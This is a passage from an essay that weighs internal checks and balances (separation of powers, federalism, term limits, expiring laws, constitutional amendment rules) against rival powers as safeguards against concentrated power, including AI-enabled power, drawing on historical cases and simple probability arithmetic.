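which is lowest when *N* = √(*D*/*p*). If *D* is 20 percent and *p* is 0.1 percent, the best number of groups is about 14. If *p* is a hundred times smaller, the best number is about 140. Publishing the weights could raise *N* to a million, and *p* would then have to be about one in 100 million to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1 percent. That may be realistic for a translation model but not for one that can design pathogens. It makes more sense to decide separately for each capability than to be for or against openness in general.

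### Checks inside one country

The argument for rivalry also assumes that no other safeguard works as well. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself. But the essay credits America's 250-year survival to the country's internal checks and balances.

James Madison argued in *Federalist* 51 (1788) that checks on power work only if each branch of government has the means to resist the others and its members have a personal motive to do so. He had argued in *Federalist* 10 (1787) that a majority is less likely to unite to oppress everyone else in a large republic, because a large republic contains more interests. The case for many rival states is similar, except that rivals within a republic share laws and can settle disputes without a war.

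Separation of powers can stop an abuse within hours. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. That night 190 lawmakers got into the parliament building and voted unanimously to end it, and he agreed to lift it before morning. No foreign country could have stopped him so quickly or easily. But the vote succeeded partly because many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and AI soldiers loyal to the president might have stopped the lawmakers from voting.

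Sometimes a country's own checks need help from abroad. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, lost an election and then refused to leave. The next month troops from Senegal and other West African countries entered the Gambia to enforce the result, and he went into exile.

Federalism lets one part of a country try a different policy, and people can move there without a visa. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, and states followed over the next fifty years until a constitutional amendment covered the whole country. Southern states used the same freedom to preserve slavery and later segregation. Ending slavery took force from outside those states, and ending legal segregation took federal courts and laws.

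Term limits, unlike foreign rivals, remove a leader on a fixed date, so nobody has to prove that the leader has governed badly. But Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their permitted time since 2000 tried to stay longer, and most of those attempts succeeded. The attempts that failed usually met widespread popular resistance. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the country's presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2.

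An expiry date means that a law's supporters have to win approval for it again. Suppose a law needs the approval of two legislative chambers and a president, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting it. Without an expiry date, the law is repealed only if all three turn against it. The chance of that is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. With an expiry date, the law ends unless all three renew it, so the chance that it ends is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The US Constitution applies this method to the army, which Congress can't fund for more than two years at a time. A legislature could make the authorization of AI weapons expire in the same way, provided the weapons stopped working when the authorization expired.

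Expiry dates often do less than this in practice, because legislators renew laws out of habit or fear. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

If a constitution is too easy to amend, a ruler can remove its other checks on power, but if it is too hard to amend, a small minority can preserve a mistake. In the United States, any 13 of the 50 states can block an amendment. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in 2009 that national constitutions had typically lasted about 19 years, and that those easier to amend tended to last longer. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Germans wrote it, but only after foreign armies had removed the Nazis, and the Western Allies had to approve it.

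In a country where internal checks already work, they are a better safeguard than rival powers, because they can remove a bad government without a war and help people who cannot leave. Rival powers matter more where those checks have failed or never existed, and can sometimes help restore them.

But rivals can also weaken checks at home. Alexander Hamilton warned in *Federalist* 8 (1787) that constant danger from abroad makes even free nations willing "to run the risk of being less free". During the Second World War the American government imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld their removal from the West Coast. *All Watched Over* gives later examples from the McCarthy era and from the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, and argues that the Soviet spies and the terrorists were real but the loss of freedom was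 not worth it.
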